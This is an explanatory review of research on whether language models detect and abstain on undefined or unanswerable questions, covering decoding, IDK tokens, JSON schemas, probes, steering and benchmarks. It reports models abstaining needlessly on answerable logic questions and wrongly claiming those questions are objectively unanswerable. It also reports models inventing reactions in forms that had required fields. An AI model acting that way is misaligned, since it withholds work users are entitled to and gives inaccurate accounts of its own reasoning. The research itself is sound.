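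A language model could in principle do the same by never producing the end-of-text token. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model tight if it ends its text with probability 1. One example in the paper is a model with two ordinary tokens, a and b. Until it writes its first b, the model at each step writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2, or ends the text with probability 0.1. After that, it can only write b. The text therefore ends only if the end-of-text token comes before the first b, which has probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. With probability 2/3, the text never ends.

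A model can have a positive chance of ending at every step and still not be tight, because that chance can shrink too quickly. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that the text is still going after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and approaches zero. But if they shrink faster, following the formula 1/(eᵗ + 1) for t = 0, 1, 2, … (0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 and so on), the text goes on forever with a probability of about 0.30. Du and colleagues show that a model is tight if and only if the chances of ending at each step, given that the text hasn't ended before, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1.

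They also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. However long the text becomes, the numbers in the last layer stay within fixed limits, and so do the logits. The end-of-text token therefore always has a probability of at least ξ, a fixed positive number. The chance that the model is still writing after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows. With ξ = 0.001, this chance is less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 tokens.

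This proof assumes that the program samples from all the tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, and other common rules keep only the top few. Welleck and colleagues prove that text generation under such rules can run forever even with a tight model, because the end-of-text token may never be among the candidates. They used greedy decoding to continue Wikipedia passages with a small version of GPT-2, and 37.9% of the continuations reached the limit of 500 tokens. A modified model whose chance of ending rises at every step always stopped before the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 27.3, compared with 20.9 for the original.

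A length limit makes generation total again, since every run either ends on its own or stops at the limit. The software can report which happened. But a text may reach the limit because the question has no answer, because the answer is long, or because the model is repeating itself.

Repetition is common even on questions that have answers. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave reasoning models problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of the harder problems and 13% of the easier ones. The larger model that had supplied its training examples looped on only 4% of all the problems. Sampling more randomly removed most of the loops. The same question can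 therefore produce endless or finite text depending on the model and the decoding rule, neither of which affects whether the question has an answer.

Undefined questions lengthen the replies of some models. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, wrote 3,246 tokens on average for the incomplete problems, compared with 1,226 for the originals. It often identified the gap early but kept revisiting the question. When the researchers asked it "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens before answering 2. But the same model wrote 3,200 tokens on average for complete problems from a harder collection, so a length threshold wouldn't distinguish a missing premise from a difficult problem. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long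 chain of reasoning first, used about 200 tokens for both the incomplete school problems and the originals.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops generally start when a model's reasoning reaches an impasse. An impasse can come from a missing premise or from a step the model is too weak to find.

### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave abstention a token of its own. They added a token named IDK to the vocabularies of existing language models and continued training them on ordinary text, without labelling any of it. Whenever a model's top prediction for the next token was wrong, the training target moved some probability from the correct token to IDK. The amount was

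λ = Π · (1 − p_correct / p_max),

where p_correct is the model's probability for the correct token, p_max is its highest probability for any token, and Π is a cap, which they set to 1/2. Suppose the training text says "Paris is the capital of France", but after "of" the model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. The target becomes 0.67 for "France" and 0.33 for IDK. If the top prediction is correct, λ is zero, and an added penalty of −log(1 − p_IDK) pushes down the probability of IDK.

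The cap keeps the correct token's target at least as high as IDK's in each example, but IDK can still become the top prediction. Suppose a hundred training sentences look alike to the model, each has a different correct next token, and λ is close to 0.5 for all of them. The best single prediction gives IDK about 0.5 and each of the hundred tokens about 0.005, because IDK is part of the target for every sentence and each ordinary token is part of the target for only one.

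The main test used Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, after further training on a billion tokens. In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all questions that it answered correctly. The original model always answered, so its precision and recall were equal.

| Test of factual knowledge | Original accuracy (%) | Precision with IDK (%) | Recall with IDK (%) |
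|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

Out of a thousand PopQA questions, the original model would answer 355 correctly and 645 incorrectly. With IDK, it would answer 205 correctly and about 57 incorrectly, and decline the other 738. It would therefore make about 588 fewer mistakes but give 150 fewer correct answers. On TriviaQA, precision rose by 20.5 points with no loss of recall.

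A method that needs no retraining came close to matching IDK. It samples several answers, groups those with similar meanings, and answers only if one group contains more than half of them. Its precision was 0.5 to 4 points lower on four of the tests and 9.4 points lower on PopQA, with similar recall. IDK has the advantage of needing only one run per question.

Training was also fragile. Without the cap and the penalty, the models learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models tested became much worse at predicting text. For summaries, Cohen and colleagues blocked the decoder from producing IDK, because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text. So the token works best on tasks that call for a short factual answer. The models also sometimes abstained in plain words. Among 200 outputs from Mistral-7B that lacked the correct answer, 16% contained words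 such as "unknown".

IDK marks a wrong or uncertain prediction, whether or not the question has an answer. If the training texts consistently continue "1/0 is" with "undefined", a model that predicts this word correctly gets a penalty for putting probability on IDK. But "My sister's name is" has many plausible continuations, so the training target often moves towards IDK even though the sister has a name. The factual tests used questions with known answers, so they measured how well the token marks answers the model doesn't know and did not test undefined inputs.

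A later design makes the decision outside the vocabulary. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a gate that blocks a reply if the model declines to answer or a separate score exceeds a threshold. In one of the paper's tests, the system received 100 questions with no supporting text, and every answer counted as an error. A gate that blocked every reply would pass, so the test only measures how reliably the gate blocks replies when evidence is missing.

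### Answer formats with no empty value

Software often accepts only part of what a language model can write. For example, a multiple-choice test might ask who was king of France in 1950 and offer Louis XIV, Louis XVI, Charles X and Louis-Philippe, labelled A to D. If the software compares only the probabilities of the four letters, it uses the model as a four-class classifier with no output for "none of these".

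A required output format can have the same effect. Many programs have a model reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields. They supply a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how a decoder can enforce the schema. After each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

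The passage gives a train's departure time but not its arrival time, and the schema has one field, for the arrival hour. Once the decoder has written `{"arrival_hour":`, the next token has to begin the value. The table uses invented probabilities for a model that correctly gives the highest probability to `null`, the JSON value for an empty field.

| Next token | Before the restriction | Field must hold a whole number | Field may hold a whole number or null |
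|---|---|---|---|
| null | 0.90 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| A quotation mark, to begin "unknown" | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

If the field must hold a whole number, the decoder discards the 94% of the probability that the model gave to other outputs and prints an hour such as 14 or 20. The finished form does not show what the decoder discarded. If the field may also be null, the model can output null to indicate that the time is missing.

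A required field must appear in the output, and a nullable field may contain null. A field can be both. In OpenAI's example of a form for meeting notes, each task must have a due date field, but the date may be null. Willison notes in *OpenAI structured outputs* that the strict mode requires every field to appear, so a developer who wants to allow an empty value has to include null or some other suitable value in the schema. OpenAI's interface also has a separate message, outside the form, for refusing unsafe requests, but it is not meant for missing information such as an arrival time.

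Without strict enforcement, a model's output can violate the schema. In *Property value in structured output can be null*, NiceWaffel reported that a model wrote null in an integer field after being instructed to in the field's description. Strict enforcement prevents this, which helps software that expects a number, but it also removes the model's only way to leave the field empty.

### Measurements with forms and lists of tools

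*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the answer format affects whether models make claims about text they haven't seen. Thirteen models were given 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply, and were asked how people had reacted. They answered in three formats: prose, a form where every field could be empty or say "insufficient evidence", and a form where every field was required and "insufficient evidence" was not an option. The table gives the percentage of outputs that made claims about the unseen replies, for seven of the models.

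| Model | Prose | Form with an empty value | Form with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The last column mainly shows whether a model completed the form, because any completed form contained an invented reaction. Haiku scored 0% by refusing in prose every time, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. The decoder did not enforce the schema in these runs, so GPT-5.5 could have refused too. GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a format can cause invented answers, since it almost never invented a reaction when the format offered an alternative.

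Most of the open models, by contrast, invented reactions in prose as well, so the form was not the main cause of their errors. Usman also ran five of them with an enforced schema that allowed empty values. These models marked the level of controversy as unknown 12 times, so they could express that a question had no answer, but they never left empty values in the fields for the sentiment, themes and typical reaction of the replies.

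The type of field matters too. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented a sentiment in all 20 trials because that field accepted only words from a fixed list. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quotation was available and never invented one. When the transcript was present, it filled in every field correctly.

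A model may choose "none" less often when an output format is enforced than when it writes freely, even if the format allows that answer. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on choosing a software tool for a request. Each of 200 requests appeared once with a list that included a suitable tool and once with a list that didn't. Each model received the requests in English and in Korean translation, with the rest of the prompt always in English, which gave six comparisons. Both the prompt and the enforced format allowed "None". Enforcing the format lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six comparisons with free writing, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and produced no clear gain in the other two.

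Part of the reason may be that the same verdict can be worded in many ways, as in the example of 1/0. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to openings such as "There is no suitable tool", 0.15 to "None" and 0.25 to the name of one tool. Most of its probability favours abstaining, but a decoder that allows only "None" and tool names removes the 0.60. The tool then has 0.625 and "None" has 0.375. Lee's measurements partly fit this explanation. The amount of probability the decoder removed strongly predicted the loss of accuracy on a request when that amount was above about 0.48, but not when it was lower.

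Enforcing the format also has benefits. When the smallest model was limited to one-line replies to English requests, it named the right tool in 16.5% of the cases that needed one. Adding the enforced format raised this to 43.0% but lowered correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5%. With Korean requests, enforcement raised correct "None" answers by 19.5 points, after the one-line limit alone had lowered them by 20.0 points. Across all the comparisons, enforcement corrected the replies in 698 cases where "None" was the right answer, and 545 of those replies had previously contained no readable answer. In those 545 cases, the format made the output usable, but this does not show that the model had become better at judging when no tool fits.

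### When an extra option raises abstention

Adding an option to abstain can also make a model abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, whose later revision covers models from 2026. They used logic questions that gave some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question in the main test had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on one collection of questions, from 61.9% to 23.2%.

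The group then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with rates differing by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving "Unknown" to another place in the list also made little difference. On questions with four ordinary options, adding "Unknown" had little effect, and the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time.

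Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention is not real uncertainty. When they removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the new answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between true and false. If a model knew the answer to a share k of these questions and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.66 when k is 0.32. By this rough estimate, the models knew about a third of the answers they had withheld. Similarly, 40.6% of their written reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". However, a large part of the abstention may still have reflected real doubt.

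The models chose "Unknown" far more often when the facts left the conclusion undecided, so their choices weren't random. They also chose it more often for problems that needed more steps. When asked why they had abstained on questions that did have answers, they attributed their own difficulty to the question, answering in at least 94.6% of cases that it was objectively unanswerable.

An "undefined" label could have the same problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are undefined, and a model labels all 50 correctly but also gives the label to 34.5% of the 950 questions with answers. It labels about 378 questions "undefined", and only 13% of those labels are correct. The figure depends on the model and the questions. In the tests with transcripts, GPT-5.5 used the empty value in Usman's forms without any such loss.

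If a model abstains more often once it has the label, that therefore doesn't show that it recognises undefined inputs. The test also needs similar questions that have answers, including hard ones, and a version in which a random word replaces "undefined". If the model chooses the random word as often as "undefined", and for the same questions, the label is working as a general way to avoid answering. Separate labels for "no answer exists" and "I can't work it out" would let a model express the difference, but the explanations that Ling and colleagues collected suggest that it might still choose the wrong one.

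## Whether language models detect undefined questions

A written reply doesn't show whether a model recognised that a question has no answer, because a model can recognise this and still try to answer. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activations just before it starts writing.

### Linear probes and the AUC

A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a layer produces for a token. The hidden state for the prompt's last token matters most here because the model uses it to choose the first token of its reply.

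A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d.

The weights w form a direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of some answerable questions from the average for some undefined ones. If the undefined questions averaged (4, 2) and the answerable ones (1, 2), the direction would be (3, 0), and only the first number in h would affect the score.

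The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, or AUROC, short for "area under the (ROC) curve". It is the chance that the probe gives a random undefined question a higher score than a random answerable one. Suppose three undefined questions score 3, 5 and 6, and three answerable ones score 1, 2 and 4. The undefined question has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since the AUC depends only on the ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many questions if its threshold is in the wrong place.

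### Impossible maths and code

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) used 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of prompts about Python code. One prompt in each pair has an answer, and the other breaks a formal rule. The undefined maths prompts ask for results such as 84 ÷ 0, the real square root of −9, or the inverse of a matrix that has none. The undefined code prompts contain expressions such as `int('abc')`, which stops with an error, or `list(count())`, which never finishes. A language model wrote the prompts, and automatic checks confirmed that the code behaved as labelled. Du and Hu excluded 0⁰ because a standard convention gives it a value. They also balanced the prompts' lengths, so length alone distinguished undefined prompts from answerable ones no better than chance (AUC 0.498).

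Their probe adds a step that removes from every hidden state the hundred directions along which hidden states vary most on answerable prompts. These directions should mostly reflect topic and phrasing. After the removal, they took the difference between the average hidden states for undefined and answerable prompts. The score is the cosine between this difference and a new hidden state, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

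The group tested 11 models, from SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, on prompts they had not used to find the direction. Across the 22 combinations of model and subject, the mean AUC was 0.939, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the extra step, the mean was 0.907. Six base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, averaged 0.977 on the maths prompts, so the signal doesn't depend on training a model to be a helpful assistant or to decline requests.

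Some kinds of problem were much harder to detect than others. The table gives the range across eight models from an earlier stage of the project.

| Kind of problem | Example | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor with an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.000 for every model |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970–1.000 |
| Inverse sine or cosine out of range | arcsin(2) | 0.746–0.990 |
| Undefined value of a trigonometric function | tan(π/2) | 0.674–0.870 |
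| Method that the object lacks | `(5).append(1)` | 0.625–0.892 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552–0.958 |

In the first two rows, one visible symbol shows that the question is undefined. To see this for the matrix, a reader has to calculate the determinant, 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, or notice that one row is twice the other. Three of the eight models scored little better than guessing on these matrices, and three others scored above 0.9. The high scores on matrices are better evidence that a model has worked something out than the perfect scores on gcd(6, π).

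### Recognition and trained refusals

Earlier research linked chat models' trained refusals of harmful requests to a single direction, the difference between a model's average hidden state for harmful requests and for harmless ones. If models handled impossible questions by the same mechanism, the direction for impossibility should resemble the one for refusal. Du and Hu found a mean cosine of only 0.087 between the two, with a range of 0.020 to 0.130. The two directions are therefore almost at right angles, though slightly more aligned than random directions would be.

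This result depends on removing the hundred directions first. With complete hidden states, the mean cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for one small model on code. Du and Hu attribute about 81% of this larger overlap to the prompts' shared topic, format and syntax. That is plausible, but "nearly at right angles" still describes only the part of the hidden state that they kept.

A low cosine is also not very surprising, since a harmful request and 84 ÷ 0 have little in common. The researchers therefore computed another direction from impossible prompts alone, which separates prompts where the model pointed out the problem from those where it answered anyway. Over six combinations of model and subject, its cosine averaged 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction.

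Du and Hu conclude that the models contain a usable signal for "no answer exists" but don't reliably use it in their replies. Two of their results complicate this conclusion. In the replies behind the 0.40 figure and two further combinations, the models pointed out the problem in 184 of 386 cases, so some connection between the signal and the reply already exists, even if it isn't the one used for harmful requests. The positive cosine also means that the signal was stronger, on average, for the prompts that the models handled correctly, so some of the wrong answers may come from a weak signal rather than a failure to use it.

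### Changing the signal

A probe can pick up a pattern that has no influence on the reply. Steering tests for influence by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model writes. Du and Hu steered four models and compared the impossibility direction with random directions of the same size. They added the impossibility direction on answerable prompts and counted how many normal answers turned into claims that the question was invalid. They also subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had handled correctly, and counted how many replies turned into ordinary answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more replies changed with the impossibility direction than with the random one, at the best of four strengths.

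| Model | Maths, adding | Maths, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Every effect is positive, but each is based on at most 50 replies, and choosing the best steering strength makes it look somewhat larger. Too much steering also turns replies into gibberish. At the highest strength, this happened to 92% of Mistral-7B's replies to answerable maths prompts, whether or not the steering direction was random.

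The labels for these replies are another weak point. A language model assigned them from a written set of rules, and a second automated pass checked a subset. The first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. In one test, the second pass rejected 10 of 37 apparent successes. Of 24 effects, 17 were smaller with the new labels than with an earlier keyword search. The effects that remain are too large and consistent to dismiss as labelling errors.

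Steering a model towards abstaining doesn't improve its judgement about which questions are answerable. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested this on questions about passages by adding a direction associated with unanswerability to the models' activations. Strong steering made two models abstain on 96.8% of questions that the passage didn't answer, but also on 95.2% of questions that it did.

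The direction that detects a property best may also differ from the one that changes it best. Suppose a model's state has two numbers, and the averages for undefined and answerable questions differ by 1 in each. Within each group, the numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. The best linear detector divides each difference by that number's variance, giving weights of 0.25 and 1, so it relies mainly on the second number. But turning a typical answerable state into a typical undefined one requires changing both numbers equally. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference in averages than the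 best probe did. A successful probe therefore doesn't identify the direction that the model uses.

In one test with factual questions, steering models towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they gave at least four times in five. These questions all had answers, so the result concerns missing knowledge, but confident answers to undefined questions might be just as hard to correct.

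### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, start from the model's logits for the first token of its reply. They define the commit-abstain margin as

margin = highest logit of any answer token − highest logit of any abstention token.

The list of abstention tokens has 17 entries, including "Unknown", "Cannot", "Sorry", and "I", as in "I don't know". Every other token counts as an answer token. If the top answer token has a logit of 14.0 and the top abstention token has 12.5, the margin is 1.5 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

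The list suits the questions in the study but would not suit division by zero. It does not include "Undefined" or "Division", so a reply that began "Division by zero is undefined" would count as an ordinary answer.

The group tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three collections of questions. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, such as ones about the future or unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that need facts from several documents, one of which is missing in the unanswerable version. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC between 0.640 and 0.913, with a mean of 0.811. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable inputs, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32%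 of the answerable inputs.

Each attention head and each feed-forward block (the simple layers between attention layers) adds its output to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately a sum of separate contributions. To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues gave every component a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with a pressure to open every gate and once with a pressure to close every gate. Some gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and others stayed open despite the pressure to close. Nguyen and colleagues call the components with these gates the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

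In one account, components that promote answering act in earlier layers, and components that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer. Moderately amplifying the components had the effects this account predicts, but removing them gave mixed results. Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the components that supposedly promote answering also made models answer more often, switching 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining.

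The way the method classifies components may explain this. It classifies a component as promoting answers if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that contributes −1 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones meets this condition, even though it pushes the model towards abstention on both. Removing it would raise the margin on unanswerable questions by 3. Some components classified as promoting answers may therefore help the model recognise unanswerable questions.

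The group also trained a small added network to decide whether to answer, using the contributions of the circuit's components. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 points, and cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network gained almost nothing from an equal number of randomly chosen components, while a simpler linear model gained 10.6 points from the circuit. So the components hold information about answerability that the model's first token doesn't fully reflect. However, the added network learned from labelled examples, which the original model did not have. Its gain also fell to 6.9 points on two new collections.

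### Kinds of undefined question

These studies use "unanswerable" to mean different things, and a probe that works for one meaning may fail for another. Lavi and colleagues looked for a direction that marks questions whose passage lacks the answer. From many candidates, they picked the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state.

In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) scored prompts by how far their hidden states lie from the average for answerable prompts of the same kind. Du built the score without labelled undefined questions and tested it on 50 pairs of maths prompts, 30 pairs about code and 10 pairs about facts, such as the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis.

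In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, testing six models on two collections of each of three kinds of question: maths problems that lacked a necessary quantity, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and questions whose answer no one knows, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

| Study | Result on the kind used to build the probe | Weak or failed transfer |
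|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues | Passages: F1 of 76–96 | False premises: F1 of 59–62 |
| Du | Maths: AUC of 0.78–0.84 | Separate test on facts: AUC of 0.66–0.71, not statistically significant |
| Du and Hu | Maths and code: AUC of 0.84–0.99 | Maths to false premises: AUC of 0.59–0.90 |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Average per model: AUC of 0.94–0.98 | Questions that nobody can answer to incomplete maths problems: AUC of 0.46–0.57 |

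The direction identified by Lavi and colleagues transferred well between passage collections. On a new collection, the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a classifier trained on the hidden states. But each new collection needed its own threshold. On SelfAware, a collection of questions on topics such as opinion and philosophy, a new threshold raised F1 scores from 46–57 to 71–79. On questions with false premises, such as the one about the king of France, scores stayed near 60 even with a new threshold. Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels, which the group found in 26 of the 100 misclassified passage questions it checked by hand.

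Du's score, like any measure of distance, may detect unusual wording. The separation was largest in layers 2 to 5, and earlier research associates the first layers mainly with wording. For 19 of the 50 undefined maths prompts, the hidden states in all three models were closer to the average factual question than to the average maths question. Many of these prompts were requests for things like "the last Fibonacci number", which reads like a factual question. Du acknowledges that unusual wording could explain part of the result. The prompts also mix undefined with unknown answers. One is a request for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, which has an answer. For factual questions, ten pairs are too few to show that no signal exists.

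Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred reliably between collections with the same kind of gap. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.97 between the two sets of maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two sets of passages. Between maths and passages, the AUC ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 at the layer that worked best across all six collections, depending on the model, the collections and the direction of transfer. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank answerable questions as more faulty than unanswerable ones. The group couldn't determine whether models represent questions that nobody can answer separately from questions with missing information, because the result changed with the layer and the method of comparison.

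A general internal marker for unanswerable questions should also work when a user reveals a problem over several messages. The group tested this by applying probes trained on single questions to conversations. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55. A system that used the probes to decide when the user had said enough would have stopped asking for details too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

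### Whether a readable signal is knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues correctly argue that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the hidden state must carry information about answerability. The prompt carries that information too, since the characters "84 ÷ 0" are enough to show that the expression is undefined. The more interesting finding is that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can show whether a question is answerable, though this is only impressive if a weighted sum of the words in the prompt can't do the same.

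Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the words in each question. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. The answerable questions in these collections come from trivia sets, while other people wrote the unanswerable ones, so the two groups differ in style. A probe's AUC of 0.995 on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that the model recognizes unanswerable questions. The same problem affects part of the evidence for the commit-abstain circuit, because its added network was trained partly on KUQ and one of its two transfer tests was SelfAware.

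Closely matched pairs give much stronger evidence. In one of the maths collections, the two versions of a problem differ by a small edit, and in MuSiQue the same question appears with and without the passage needed to answer it. The word classifier scored 0.24 on the maths pairs and 0.48 on MuSiQue, while probes still separated the two versions well. The hidden states must therefore reflect how the parts of the prompt fit together.

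Du and Hu's pairs rule out some shortcuts. The impossibility direction separated impossible from answerable problems with an AUC of 0.96, but hard from easy answerable problems with an AUC of only 0.61, so it doesn't simply measure difficulty. Du and Hu tested five alternative explanations, but not the presence of telltale symbols such as π or a minus sign. A model can recognize division by zero from the symbols alone, which wouldn't show that it has a general concept of a missing answer.

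A high overall AUC doesn't show that a probe can predict the model's mistakes, because a probe that had learned only which items were unanswerable would also do well. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) therefore scores its probe separately on unanswerable items, where it has to predict which ones the model will answer wrongly.

Researchers can also test whether the signal helps a model decide when to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models fail to abstain "despite having the cognitive ability to detect the unanswerability". It proposes using a probe to stop a model's reasoning when a maths problem seems unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this method on a small Qwen3 reasoning model. The model's accuracy at abstaining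 was 79.2% with the probe and 79.4% without it, while further training raised accuracy to 83.4%. The prompt already told the model to stop if information was missing, so the probe may have added little.

Kamiński and colleagues found something similar with four models. With no special instructions, the models responded correctly to 32% to 43% of single questions, answering or abstaining as required. Using a probe to block answers to apparently unanswerable questions raised this to 52% to 61%, and a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it to 58% to 66%. The instruction's effect is in some ways better evidence than the probe's that the models recognize unanswerable questions, because it shows that they can use this information themselves when prompted.

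The evidence supports the claim that these models represent some kinds of undefinedness before they write an answer. Saying that a model "knows" a question is undefined suggests that it would also recognise the same fault in new wording or in a conversation, and could act on it. The failures of transfer are evidence against this broader claim, at least for the models tested this way.

### Small models and frontier models

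Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers mostly study models with downloadable weights. The largest in these studies has 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. The strongest commercial models may recognise more undefined questions. On the impossible maths prompts, the AUC was 0.880 for the smallest model and 0.993 for one with 32 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, within each model family, the margin generally separated questions better in larger models. But their added network still improved decisions by 6.3 points on average in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, so even at that size the models' own decisions did not make full use of the signal.

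Reasoning models raise a different problem, because most of these probes take their reading before the model generates its first token. A reasoning model may detect that a matrix has no inverse only after writing "the determinant is 4 − 4 = 0". A weak signal at the end of the prompt therefore would not show that the model will fail to detect this, and a probe would need another reading after the calculation to test whether it had.

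## How often models answer undefined questions, and how training changes it

An internal signal that a question has no answer is useful only if it affects the reply. Researchers test this by giving models undefined questions and counting how many the models reject. They also include questions that have answers, to count needless rejections.

### Impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair consists of a solvable problem and a version with a single value or assumption changed so that the situation is physically impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the correct solution has its left end lifting by 3.49 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm lower. Two independent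 numerical methods confirmed the answers to the valid problems and the flaws in the impossible ones.

The prompts didn't warn the models about flaws. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older or smaller Claude models rejected far fewer: Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving valid problems doesn't fully explain the differences. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems.

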